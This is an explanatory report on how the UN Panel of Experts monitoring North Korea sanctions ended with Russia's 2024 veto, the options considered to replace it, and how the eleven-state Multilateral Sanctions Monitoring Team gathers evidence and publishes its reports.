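# The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team and North Korea sanctions after the UN panel

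## What did the UN panel do, and how did a veto end it?

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team is a group of eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, that investigates and reports on breaches of the United Nations sanctions against North Korea. The states set it up outside the UN in October 2024. A UN body, the Panel of Experts, had done this work for almost fifteen years until April 2024. The panel closed because Russia vetoed the resolution that would have extended it. The sanctions remain in force, and every state has the same duties under them as before the veto.

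### What the resolutions forbid

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France), and it can impose measures that bind every UN member. After North Korea first tested a nuclear device, in October 2006, the Council adopted resolution 1718, which ordered the country to give up its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles and imposed the first sanctions. Nine more resolutions followed by December 2017, in response to five further nuclear tests and many missile launches. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) lists all ten. As permanent members, Russia and China could have vetoed any of them, but they let them all pass. The resolutions are still legally binding on all member states, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament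 chief, reminded the Council in June 2024, two months after the panel closed (Global Issues, *Top UN official calls for strict compliance with sanctions on DPR Korea*, 2024).

The Council imposed the arms embargo in stages. In 2006 it banned states from buying heavy weapons from North Korea or selling them to it. The ban covered tanks, armoured vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles. Resolution 1874, which followed the second nuclear test in 2009, widened the ban to all arms leaving North Korea and nearly all arms going in, with an exception for small arms. Resolution 2270 removed that exception in 2016. Apart from narrow exemptions, states may not buy any weapons or ammunition from North Korea or sell it any.

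The embargo also bars states from giving North Korea, or accepting from it, technical training, advice or assistance connected with the supply, manufacture, maintenance or use of arms. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reads resolutions 1718, 1874 and 2270 together as a broad ban on military training. On that reading, a foreign army that teaches North Korean soldiers to use artillery or drones violates the ban.

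The later resolutions targeted fuel and foreign currency. Under resolution 2397, of December 2017, North Korea may import no more than 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum products, such as petrol and diesel, per calendar year, and supplying states must report their deliveries to the UN. North Koreans working abroad also earn money for their government. Resolution 2375 forbids states to issue them work permits without special approval, and resolution 2397 requires states to send home those already earning income there, with a limited exception.

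The sanctions depend on national governments because the Council has no customs officers or port inspectors. Each state must implement them in its own jurisdiction and report to the UN on how it has done so, but many have not reported. Pascale Baeriswyl, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council's sanctions committee, complained about the missing reports at a briefing on 20 March 2024. In the 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2024), she also described the North Korea measures as the most comprehensive UN sanctions then in place and conceded that they require a lot from member states.

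### The committee and its experts

The committee is called the 1718 Committee, after the first resolution. All fifteen Council members sit on it. It advises governments on how to apply the sanctions, adds people, companies and ships to the sanctions list (known as designation) and grants exemptions. Most exemptions are for aid. Baeriswyl counted 99 humanitarian requests that the committee had approved since 2018. The committee acts only by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

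The sanctions committee had no investigators until 12 June 2009, when the Security Council created the Panel of Experts through resolution 1874. The panel began with seven members and gained an eighth in 2013, according to the committee's annual report (United Nations, 2018). The UN Secretary-General appointed them after consulting the committee, and chose them for their expertise in fields such as missiles, export controls, shipping or finance. They were supposed to be independent of their governments. But according to the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, the panel always included an expert from each of the Council's five permanent members, including China and Russia, plus one from Japan and one from South Korea.

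The United Nations describes the panel's task as gathering and examining information from states, UN bodies and others about how governments were applying the sanctions, especially about breaches. The panel worked under the committee's direction and could not punish anyone. It usually delivered a midterm and a final report each year, first to the committee for discussion and then to the Council, and it proposed names for the sanctions list. It published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. Governments used them to tighten customs and export controls, and companies used them to check their business partners. The reports argued for more pressure, but the International Crisis Group points out that the panel also flagged the need for relief from sanctions on humanitarian grounds.

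The panel's last report, of 7 March 2024, ran to 615 pages. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis on a website devoted to North Korea, highlights the report's finding that North Korean ships had made 87 oil deliveries to the country's ports by the end of September 2023 and had probably carried two or three times what the yearly cap allows. Fifty-five states called for action, which Russia and China blocked. The panel could establish a likely breach, but the committee could not respond without the agreement of governments that did not want to act.

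The panel also depended on the Council to renew its mandate, or authority to monitor, about once a year. For most of the panel's life, renewal was a formality. In 2018, for example, the Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate to April 2019 (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, 2018).

### From inquiry to veto

George Lopez, an American sanctions scholar who served on the panel in 2010–2011 and again in 2022–2023, traces the trouble to the spring of 2023, and to a short passage and a photograph in one of the panel's reports. The passage and photograph concerned rail traffic between North Korea and Russia that the panel linked to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. In the USIP interview *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*, he recalls that the passage angered Moscow, and that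 China then insisted that the panel's British coordinator be replaced as the condition for the panel's survival. Davenport (2024) writes in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that Russia had also tried to narrow the panel's work during the 2023 renewal.

Over the following year the panel investigated a much larger case, the suspected shipment of North Korean ammunition to Russia. Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and cargo ships had begun to run between the North Korean port of Rajin and Russia's Far East. The panel's final report traced the voyages of two of them, the *Angara* and the *Maria*. It described, for instance, how the *Angara* delivered 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility on 12 September 2023, and it set out information suggesting that the cargo was explosive and went on by rail to a military depot near the front. The experts had not seen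 inside any of the containers. 38 North, which does not support Russia's position, concedes that there was no irrefutable direct evidence that the shipments were weapons, but judges that the report came very close to that conclusion.

The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on North Korea, had by then circulated a first draft of the next renewal, on 26 February 2024. *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the negotiations. China wanted to drop the midterm report and to require the committee to endorse each of the panel's reports before it went to the Council. Because the committee works by consensus, the second change would have let any of its fifteen members block a report. Russia asked for a sunset clause, under which the sanctions themselves would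 expire unless the Council renewed them every year.

Most of the other members opposed these demands, and the Americans offered smaller concessions. Under their proposal, the midterm report would become confidential, and the committee's chair would brief the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. The Council would also declare itself ready to review, by 30 April 2025, whether the sanctions were still appropriate. Russia and China rejected successive drafts on 18 and 21 March. The Americans postponed a vote planned for 22 March in the hope of a deal, but none was reached.

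The Security Council voted on a draft resolution to extend the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports thirteen votes in favour, one against (Russia) and one abstention (China). The draft received four more votes than it needed, but it failed because Russia's vote was a veto.

Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, gave reasons that concerned both the sanctions and the panel. He argued that the Council should revise the sanctions because the situation around the Korean peninsula had changed fundamentally. The measures, he said, had neither achieved their aims nor encouraged dialogue, and they were a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He accused the panel of playing into Western hands and, as Davenport quotes him, spreading "biased information". China's representative agreed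 that sanctions should not last indefinitely, and said that the existing ones had made tensions worse.

The states that had voted for renewal did not believe this was the real motive. The American representative said Russia had vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun in the past year to report on Russia's own violations. The South Korean representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught red-handed. Malta's representative objected more narrowly that a review of the sanctions, whatever one thinks of them, should be kept separate from the renewal of an independent panel. She added that the draft already contained significant compromises.

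Russia wanted to loosen the sanctions long before it vetoed the panel's renewal. It supported a draft resolution to ease them that China circulated in October 2021, well before the shipments began. But Russia held the same view in March 2023, when it voted to renew the panel. The difference a year later was that the panel was documenting Russia's own dealings. Opposition to the sanctions is also an odd reason to close the panel, which did not impose them, and North Koreans are no better off without a monitor. Bias would be a better reason, and Russia's charge has some merit, because much of the material on the *Angara* came from member states, some of which had an obvious interest in exposing Russia. But the charge is harder to reconcile with the panel's composition and its record on humanitarian relief.

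On 11 April, when the UN General Assembly debated the veto, Russia announced its own draft resolution, and it circulated the text the next day. The draft would have extended the panel for a year, provided that the Council also declared it imperative to take a decision on updating the sanctions. This complicates the view that Russia simply wanted to silence the panel, since it was apparently prepared to accept an extension on that condition, though the others had just refused a similar one. Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) relates that Russia seemed to pause the talks on this draft on 30 April, the day the panel's mandate expired. Three of the panel's experts had gone to Ukraine earlier that month, and Reuters reported on 29 April that they had told the committee that debris from a missile that landed in Kharkiv in January came from a North Korean Hwasong-11 ballistic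 missile.

### Why the sanctions outlived their monitor

A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. A veto can only stop the Council from acting, so who benefits from it depends on what happens if the Council does nothing.

The panel had a fixed end date and would close unless the Council renewed it, so Russia's veto was enough to end it even though thirteen members voted for renewal. The sanctions have no end date. They continue unless the Council passes a new resolution to repeal them, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto.

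This is also why the sunset clause was so hard to accept. It would have required the sanctions to be renewed every year, as the panel was, so either Russia or China could have ended them a year later by vetoing the renewal, even with no support from other members. The Americans and their allies would have kept the panel for another twelve months but risked losing the sanctions it monitored.

The 1718 Committee survived for the same reason as the sanctions, and its chair was due to brief the Council again in May 2024. It can still grant exemptions and receive reports from governments, but it is unlikely to be able to add names to the sanctions list for trade involving Russia or China, because both are members. A former finance expert on the panel, writing in RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, expected the sanctions to persist in a zombie-like state, "neither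 updated nor monitored". Any government may still seize a cargo or refuse a work permit under the resolutions, so 38 North's prediction that the sanctions would not be enforceable at all is too strong as a statement about the law. Several Council members said after the vote that they would keep monitoring and enforcing the sanctions, though they could no longer rely on a UN body to collect the evidence. The Council could ask the Secretary-General to reconstitute the panel, but that would take a new resolution, which Russia could also veto.

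## What could replace a vetoed monitor?

The panel's supporters began looking for a replacement before it closed, but by 11 April 2024 nobody had settled what it would be. The United Nations' *Amid Spectre of Nuclear Conflict in Korean Peninsula* quotes South Korea's delegate, who told the General Assembly that day, "We will find another way".

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, discussed the question on a trip to Japan and South Korea the following week. On 16 April, near the border with North Korea, she promised "some out-of-the-box thinking", according to Fox News' *US envoy to UN urges Russia, China to halt support* (2024). In Seoul the next day she said that the panel's work must not lapse. She expected no help from Russia or China, and The Korea Times (2024) reported that the talks could go ahead without them. In her most specific remark, quoted in Security Council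 Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2024), she said the Americans were working on something in the General Assembly, were pressing the Secretary-General to "do something out of his office", and were "also looking at options outside of the UN".

On 1 May, the day after the panel's mandate expired, Thomas-Greenfield delivered a statement on behalf of 50 UN members and the European Union's delegation. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, published the full text as *Joint Statement on the 1718 Committee Panel of Experts*. The signatories complained that the veto had deprived governments of information they needed to carry out resolutions that still bind them. They wrote that "we must now consider how to continue access" to independent analysis, but did not commit to a method. When reporters asked Thomas-Greenfield what the alternative was, she said the United States was working with Japan and South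 Korea on "a number of possibilities", Firstpost reported.

Thirty-eight of the fifty signatories are European, counting Cyprus and Georgia. Three are Latin American and none is African. Brazil had praised the panel in the April debate but did not sign.

### What each route would have required

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, so Russia would have needed the support of many other states to stop the Assembly from creating a monitor. In the April debate, several delegations asked the Assembly to consider continuing the panel's functions, according to the UN General Assembly's official summary, *The 68th and 69th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *69th plenary meeting* (2024), the verbatim record of the afternoon, records that Austria's ambassador saw "no legal impediment" to the Assembly taking on this role. Canada's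 ambassador said that if the Council had not acted by 30 April, his country would join Austria and others in finding a way for the Assembly to do so.

In Security Council Report's outline, the new body would analyse information on the sanctions and make recommendations, much as the panel had, and report to the Secretary-General. He could pass its reports to the 1718 Committee or to the president of the Council, and interested governments could also send them to the committee's chair. The Council could therefore receive the reports without the committee's endorsement, which China had wanted to require for the panel's reports. The UN budget or donors would have to fund the body. The Assembly can call on states to cooperate with a body it creates but, unlike the Council, cannot oblige them to.

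Russia could have argued that Article 12 of the UN Charter ruled out this route. The article bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is exercising its functions in respect of it, and North Korea is still on the Council's agenda and the 1718 Committee still meets. But the Assembly has often dealt with matters that were also before the Council. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, observed that this accepted practice "is consistent with Article 12(1)". The objection would probably not have blocked a new monitor, though opponents could have kept raising it for years.

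The Secretary-General's role is less clear, because Thomas-Greenfield gave no details of what he was supposed to do "out of his office". Presumably he could have told a few officials to compile public information and whatever governments sent them. He would not have needed a vote for that, but a larger staff would have required either donor funding or a vote, since member states approve the UN budget. His officials could have questioned governments, but the governments could have declined to answer. No state could have vetoed the work. Still, the Secretary-General serves all the members, including Russia, and he may not have wanted to restart an inquiry on his own authority just after a permanent member had shut it down.

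George Lopez, the former panel expert, told USIP that summer that the Secretary-General "must become engaged in this crisis", which suggests he was not. Lopez wanted him to appoint a group of eminent persons and give them three years to examine what had gone right and wrong in the cases of Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Such a group would not have tracked ships, though the Council might have learned something from it.

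A body outside the UN is the easiest to create because any governments that want one can set it up, pay for it and lend it staff, and Russia has no vote on whether it continues. But states outside the group haven't agreed to it and are free to ignore its questions. Lopez reported that many UN members thought this approach too hostile because it looked to them like a new alliance against North Korea.

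He also described a proposal to work through the 1718 Committee's chair, who could ask a coalition of member states to investigate evasion. This would have linked the coalition to the UN, and UN humanitarian officials could have kept reporting to the chair about conditions in North Korea. The proposal had no chance because the committee would have had to approve it by consensus.

### The Assembly's investigators in Syria

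The Assembly had already done something similar for Syria. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a draft Council resolution that would have referred the situation there to the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016 the General Assembly created an investigative body by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions and 21 members not voting. The opponents included Russia, China, Syria, Iran and North Korea (Human Rights Watch, 2016). Abstentions do not count as votes cast in the Assembly, so the proposal won almost nine tenths of the vote.

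The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2016), tasked the new body with collecting and preserving evidence of serious crimes in Syria and preparing files for courts that might try them. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to draft the terms of reference within 20 working days and to recruit staff. It requested that the whole UN system cooperate, including by opening its records. It could only call on states and the parties to the conflict to cooperate.

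Funding took longer to settle. The mechanism depended at first on voluntary contributions. The Secretary-General then proposed to finance it from the regular UN budget, with $17.81 million and 60 temporary posts for 2020, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU and Member States safeguard UN annual budget for 2020*. At the end of 2019 Russia asked the Assembly's budget committee to delete every reference to the mechanism from the programme plan. The committee refused by 88 votes to 18, with 47 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *In First Annual Budget Since 1973, Fifth Committee Approves $3.07 Billion*. Syria's delegate called the mechanism illegal and said that its sponsors should have their own taxpayers pay for it. He and the Russian delegate said that they would take the decision into account when paying their own UN dues.

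Opponents forced another vote during the talks on the 2022 budget, and Syria again invoked Article 12. They tried again in late 2023, but the committee kept the mechanism's programme by 82 votes to 14, with 14 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia lost each time. The Assembly route therefore works in the sense that a determined permanent member could neither prevent the mechanism nor close it. But the mechanism relied on donations for its first three years, and its supporters have had to defend its funding repeatedly since.

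The Syrian mechanism is a weaker precedent for the job the panel did. It builds files for prosecutors, who may use them years later. Customs officers, banks and insurers need public information, soon, about which ships and companies are breaking the sanctions on North Korea. Lopez noted that a body on the Syrian model would testify to the Assembly about what it had investigated instead of writing reports. The Assembly could have written different terms for North Korea, as Security Council Report assumed in its sketch, but supporters would then have had to draft a new text instead of copying one that had already passed.

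### How the chemical weapons inspectors got past the veto

A closer parallel to the panel's end is the end of an investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. In 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the attackers. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. The investigators concluded that Syria's armed forces were responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate later that year.

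This time the supporters could turn to the OPCW itself. Eleven states requested a special session of its members in a letter of 30 May 2018. Eight of the eleven, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, later helped found the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, reports that more than 64 countries backed the request.

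The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records each vote at the session, which was held in The Hague on 26 and 27 June. The United Kingdom proposed that OPCW staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, but none received more than 23 votes. The British text then passed by 82 votes to 24. That was 77 per cent of the votes cast, and the Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms* (2018) explains that it needed two thirds. India and South Africa voted against it, along with Russia and China, but nine African states, including Nigeria and Ghana, voted in favour. The 50-state statement on North Korea did not have such broad support.

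Russia and its allies tried again in November 2018, but their proposal to curb the new powers lost by 82 votes to 30, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018). The OPCW's attribution team, the Investigation and Identification Team, later found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had used chemical weapons in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. HSToday reports that the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, then adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, again by a vote.

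The OPCW's members could do this despite the Russian veto because they did not need the Security Council's permission. The OPCW exists under a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its member states meet as a conference in which each has one vote. The conference may decide any matter within the treaty's scope. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the decision the members adopted in June, cites the treaty articles that give the conference this power and that make the organisation's staff responsible for verification.

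They also had investigators to assign. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission was already examining whether chemical attacks had taken place in particular Syrian towns, although it did not identify the attackers. The conference could therefore build on an existing organisation with its own staff and budget. Syria was a party to the treaty and took part in the session, so it could hardly claim that the organisation had no legitimate role in the matter, even if it rejected the decision.

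Supporters of the North Korea panel had nothing comparable. Only the Council and the 1718 Committee oversee the sanctions, and Russia can block a decision in either. Governments did not join the sanctions by treaty, so the thirteen states that voted for renewal had no conference of parties to appeal to. There is also no standing inspectorate for the trade concerned. The International Atomic Energy Agency is responsible for nuclear material, and its inspectors have no authority over shipments of artillery shells or contracts for building workers.

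Lopez saw promise in assembling a substitute from existing organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Maritime Organization and the UN's humanitarian office would join research groups such as C4ADS in reporting on the subjects the panel had covered. This would have kept some connection to the UN, which many members wanted. But somebody would have had to direct and fund the work, and several of these bodies answer to member states including Russia and China.

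Some evidence came from outside researchers in the meantime. In an undated joint statement published by Italy's Mission to the UN, a group of governments introduced a briefing by an independent think tank that had examined missile debris in Ukraine and attributed it to North Korea. The briefing was useful on that one question, which the researchers had already answered, but it could not provide regular reporting on oil deliveries, cyber theft and other subjects.

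### Why eleven states went ahead on their own

Lopez told USIP in the summer of 2024 that the Assembly option "seems to have run out of momentum". He did not say why, but a likely explanation is that even those who favoured it had doubts. Security Council Report wrote at the end of April that Switzerland was open to a solution in the Assembly, but that other members worried about unforeseen consequences and the precedent it would set, and some preferred to keep the matter in the Council.

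If the Assembly took over the monitoring of one set of Council sanctions, it could set a precedent for taking over others, or for investigating matters that the United States, the United Kingdom or France would rather keep in the Council. These three states were among the panel's main defenders, but because they also have vetoes, they had less reason than Austria or Mexico to want a stronger Assembly. How much this influenced them in 2024 can only be inferred.

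It is less plausible that the sponsors expected to lose. The Syrian mechanism had won 105 votes, and in the April debate speakers from several regions regretted the end of the panel. Only fifty states signed the statement criticising Russia, but others might well have voted for a monitor or abstained, and abstentions would not have counted against it. The sponsors could probably have won a respectable majority, but they would have had to negotiate the mandate with states that cared more about the humanitarian effects of sanctions than about arms sales to Russia, and then find money for the monitor.

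The United States, South Korea, Japan and the eight other participating states announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in Seoul on 16 October 2024. Kim Hong-kyun, South Korea's vice foreign minister, said North Korea had kept violating the sanctions during the many discussions about an effective replacement for the panel. He concluded that "we should not delay any longer and should quickly fill the gap", according to RBC-Ukraine's *US, South Korea, and Japan create group to monitor sanctions* (2024), which draws on Reuters.

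By then the gap had lasted five and a half months, so the coalition was not quick either. The Assembly could in theory have moved as fast, since it gave the Secretary-General less than a month to draw up terms of reference for the Syrian mechanism. But a resolution on North Korea was not close to a vote by October, and a new UN body would then have had to hire investigators and find donors, whereas the eleven could use officials and intelligence they already had. Kim's argument is a convincing reason not to wait any longer, but it does not explain why the eleven could not also sponsor an Assembly resolution. Kim himself said that they would keep looking for ways to restore the UN framework.

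Control over the work must also have been attractive. Eleven like-minded governments can choose their subjects and publish without first discussing a draft with Russia and China. Ethan Hee-seok Shin, a legal analyst at the Transitional Justice Working Group in Seoul, expected the team to monitor North Korea more effectively for this reason, though without the legitimacy of a UN operation.

### What they gave up

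The most obvious loss was the Security Council mandate, without which the team's eleven states can ask questions only on their own behalf. They also lost UN funding, the UN's procedure for appointing experts, and the panel's standing right to submit findings and proposed designations to the 1718 Committee.

They also gave up the panel's mixed membership. Its Russian and Chinese experts had made reports harder to agree on, but also harder to dismiss as Western. Brazil's ambassador had valued this balance, and before the panel closed he warned of a future with "no shared document and no shared facts" on North Korea, and of narrower, more one-sided sources. He was urging the Council to compromise, but his warning also applies with some force to a coalition of the United States and its partners.

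Another, less visible loss was the panel's humanitarian work. Lopez recalls that its inquiries and meetings led to new exemptions from the sanctions and gave governments information that aid organisations in North Korea could not publish themselves. Aid workers who need Pyongyang's permission to stay have good reason to be more careful with a group that North Korea regards as hostile.

In exchange, the eleven states got a monitor that Russia cannot shut down. The table compares their choice with the alternatives, including working through the OPCW, which was possible for Syria but not for North Korea.

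| Route | Who can create it | Who pays | What it may ask of states | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly mechanism | A majority of voting UN members; two thirds on questions of peace and security | Donors or the UN budget | Cooperation, which the Assembly can urge but not impose | No single state, but opponents can contest its budget |
| Secretary-General's office | The Secretary-General | The UN budget or donors | Voluntary answers | Nobody formally; he needs political backing, and members' votes for a larger budget |
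| Coalition outside the UN | Any group of willing states | Its members | Voluntary answers | No outside state |
| Treaty body such as the OPCW | Two thirds of the treaty's members that vote | The organisation's budget | Cooperation that the treaty already requires | More than a third of the members that vote |

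## How does the eleven-state team work?

The eleven governments founded the team with a three-paragraph joint statement dated 16 October 2024 (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, 2024). In it they declare their "intention to establish" a multilateral mechanism to monitor and report breaches of the sanctions. Its one goal is to help states carry out the sanctions in full by publishing information "based on rigorous inquiry". The governments add that the path to dialogue remains open.

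The statement that set up the team is a declaration of intent. It doesn't set out what each party has to do, how others can join or how a member can leave, as a treaty normally would. No parliament had to ratify it, and a government that lost interest could leave without breaking any obligation. The statement also doesn't create a separate legal entity, so the eleven governments jointly publish whatever the team produces.

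The statement also sets no end date, which seems to have been part of the appeal of this form. *New multinational body launched to monitor North Korea sanctions* (Seo, 2024) reports that South Korea, the United States and Japan worried that a team under the General Assembly might need a new resolution every year to extend its mandate.

Kim Hong-kyun, the South Korean vice minister, said the team was open to other countries "committed to the robust implementation of the sanctions", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, allies to monitor North Korea sanction violations with new body* (2024). Daum's *New multilateral N. Korea sanctions monitoring team debuts in Seoul* (2024) reports that his ministry hoped to attract members from the Global South. Nobody explained who would decide whether an applicant was committed enough. The question has not become pressing, because the team's September 2026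 report lists the same eleven states as the founding statement.

The team's only known body is a Steering Committee, which first met in Washington on 19 February 2025, four months after the team's launch. In a joint statement on the meeting, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025) slightly widened its purpose to include publishing information on "successful enforcement efforts" as well as on violations. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the team had called for more countries to join the effort, but the statement itself asks all states to join "global efforts to maintain international peace and security" and does not mention membership.

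### What the eleven have not made public

Neither founding text names a chair or mentions a secretariat, staff, budget or voting rule, and neither do the background notes that open the second and third reports. Stars and Stripes describes the team as made up of officials from the eleven states, so presumably each government pays its own people and the shared costs are small. The states launched the team just before a meeting of the South Korean, American and Japanese vice foreign ministers, and Daum took the timing as a clear sign that those three countries lead it. That is plausible, but the eleven have not said who edits the reports or what happens when they disagree.

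In practice each government can probably refuse its consent to a report. All eleven sign the joint statement that accompanies each report, and their ambassadors wrote to the Security Council in May 2025 "upon instructions from our respective Governments". A government that objected strongly to a finding could decline to sign, but it is not known whether one objection would remove the finding or only soften its wording.

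Outsiders knew much more about how the UN panel worked than they know about the team. Harvard Law School's *SBSCs Primer* (2024) explains that such panels are subsidiary organs of the Security Council under Article 29 of the UN Charter, and a department of the UN Secretariat gives them administrative support. The UN hires the experts as consultants instead of staff to protect their independence, though critics say the conditions may keep it from getting the best people. The team's officials have no comparable protection. They work for foreign ministries and other agencies that have policies on North Korea, Russia and China. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (April 2025) said that how the member states safeguard their delegates' independence would be critical. The eleven states have not published any rules on this.

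### Choosing a theme

Each report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team covers one main theme, whereas the UN panel reported on the sanctions as a whole. The first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which the team called "one of the most outstanding issues". The team said in a footnote that later reports would cover other violations. The second report, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and IT workers, and the third, in September 2026, covered North Korean labourers abroad.

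Focusing on a single theme lets the team go into detail. The second report runs to more than 130 pages, many of them annexes with names and account details that a bank or an employer can check. But this focus leaves other sanctions uncovered for now. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024) lists about twenty kinds of measure, including bans on trade in coal, seafood, textiles and luxury goods, and none of these bans has yet been a theme. Ship-to-ship cargo transfers at sea have not been a theme either, although Kim cited them at the launch as one reason the team could not wait. According to Asia Business Daily's *UN Security Council Expert Panel Blocked by Russian Obstruction*, Kim expected comprehensive reports to become possible once more countries took part.

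Seo reports that South Korean officials also expected the team to publish more often than the panel, which reported twice a year, and to add detailed briefs on particular issues. One official listed the lack of a fixed schedule among the team's advantages. So far the team has published three reports in the 23 months since its launch, whereas the panel would have delivered about four. The second came almost five months after the first, and the third almost eleven months after that.

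### Collecting and checking the evidence

Once the participating states have a theme, they pool what they know about it. Their ambassadors later said that the first report "consolidates information" the states had provided. The states added outside work, including analyses of missile debris by Conflict Armament Research, a British research organisation, and studies of shipping by the Open Source Centre, which works from public data. They also used commercial ship-tracking data and press articles. The report covers events up to 30 April 2025 and appeared on 29 May, so the final editing must have been quick. The panel's last report covered the period to January 2024 and came out in early March.

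The team reveals very little about where its governments' information comes from. Of the first report's 42 numbered paragraphs, 19 attribute a claim to "an MSMT participating state" without naming it, and many images carry the same credit. Readers cannot tell whether those claims came from one government or several. The states presumably want to hide what their satellites and informants can see, but the wording also lets the other ten publish a claim without vouching for it. The report uses the plural for shared views, as when "MSMT participating states assess" that Russia had not told the 1718 Committee about all its oil deliveries.

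The first report makes no general claim that several sources support each finding. One passage gives a participating state's figure for ammunition deliveries alongside a much lower estimate by the Open Source Centre for a different period. Readers can see the disagreement, but the report does not try to reconcile the two figures.

By October 2025 the states were offering stronger assurances about their evidence. In the background note to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), they write that they have evaluated the content and corroborated it against multiple sources, "lending high confidence to the assertions herein". Their estimate of stolen cryptocurrency includes only thefts that they could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, and they warn that the true total may be higher. But a single confidence rating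 for the whole report is of limited use, because a well-documented bank transfer and a guess at who ordered it do not deserve the same confidence. Intelligence agencies often rate their judgements one by one for this reason.

The second report also relied on companies in a way the first had not. The states thank six for contributing directly: Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments; the security firms DTEX, Mandiant (part of Google Cloud), Palo Alto Networks and Sekoia.io; and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Such firms see payments, intrusions and job applications that a foreign ministry does not. The states say they did not assess any company's compliance programme or "assign culpability to particular services or companies". This was a considerable concession, since North Korean hackers and IT workers need companies' services to move money and find jobs, but without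 it firms would have had less reason to hand over data.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), uses only government and open-source information, according to its background note. The states again claim high confidence, but on weaker grounds. They concede that they could not independently verify everything in the media reports they cite, and write that the content "corroborates the MSMT's understanding" of the labour programme. In the second report, several sources were supposed to support each claim, whereas in the third the states seem to accept a claim if it fits what they already believed. Press reports selected because they agree with the governments' view of the programme will not correct any errors in it.

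### Warning the countries named

With its third report, the team introduced prenotification, which means telling governments before publication that a report will name their countries. It notified 35 countries, nearly all of those identified in the report, and gave them the opportunity to respond. At least 17 countries are suspected of still hosting North Korean workers. The team notified more countries than that, probably because an annex also lists past hosts. Neither the introduction to the first report nor the background note to the second mentions a similar step.

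The team decides which governments' responses to print. It included those that gave "new, substantive information" about the workers or described what the government had done about them, so a government that merely denied having such workers could not count on its denial being printed. The background note does not give the length of the notice period or name the countries that received no notice.

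Prenotification resembles the panel's right of reply but is narrower. Before publishing, the panel offered states, companies and individuals involved in evasion a chance to defend or explain themselves. The team describes its notices as going to governments, and does not mention a similar offer to the companies and people it names. In 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), the panel's coordinator until April 2023 said he wanted any successor to keep the right of reply, although he recalled that nobody involved in evasion had ever answered helpfully in his time.

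To encourage useful answers, the team now offers recognition to countries that provide evidence of investigations or of sending workers home. It may highlight these efforts in later publications or events. This carries out the Steering Committee's plan to report successful enforcement too, and gives lax governments a reason to act after a report is published instead of just disputing it.

### Publication and the letter to the Council

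The team publishes its reports on its own website, and on the same day the participating states issue a joint statement through their foreign ministries. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2025) is one version of the statement that accompanied the first report. That report ends with eight recommendations to "the international community". One is to work in the 1718 Committee to designate more people, companies and ships, and another repeats the panel's advice on oil smuggling by sea.

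The team has no mandate from the Security Council and does not report to it. But the team's members are all UN members, and any UN member can ask the Council's president to circulate a letter. On 29 May 2025, the day the first report appeared, the heads of the eleven states' missions in New York sent such a letter with the report attached. The UN circulated it on 3 June as Security Council document S/2025/340. This did not require a vote, so Russia could not veto it.

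The document number makes the report easy to find and cite in UN debates, but it does not mean that the Council has approved any of it. The UN circulated the annexed report only in English, the language in which the ambassadors submitted it.

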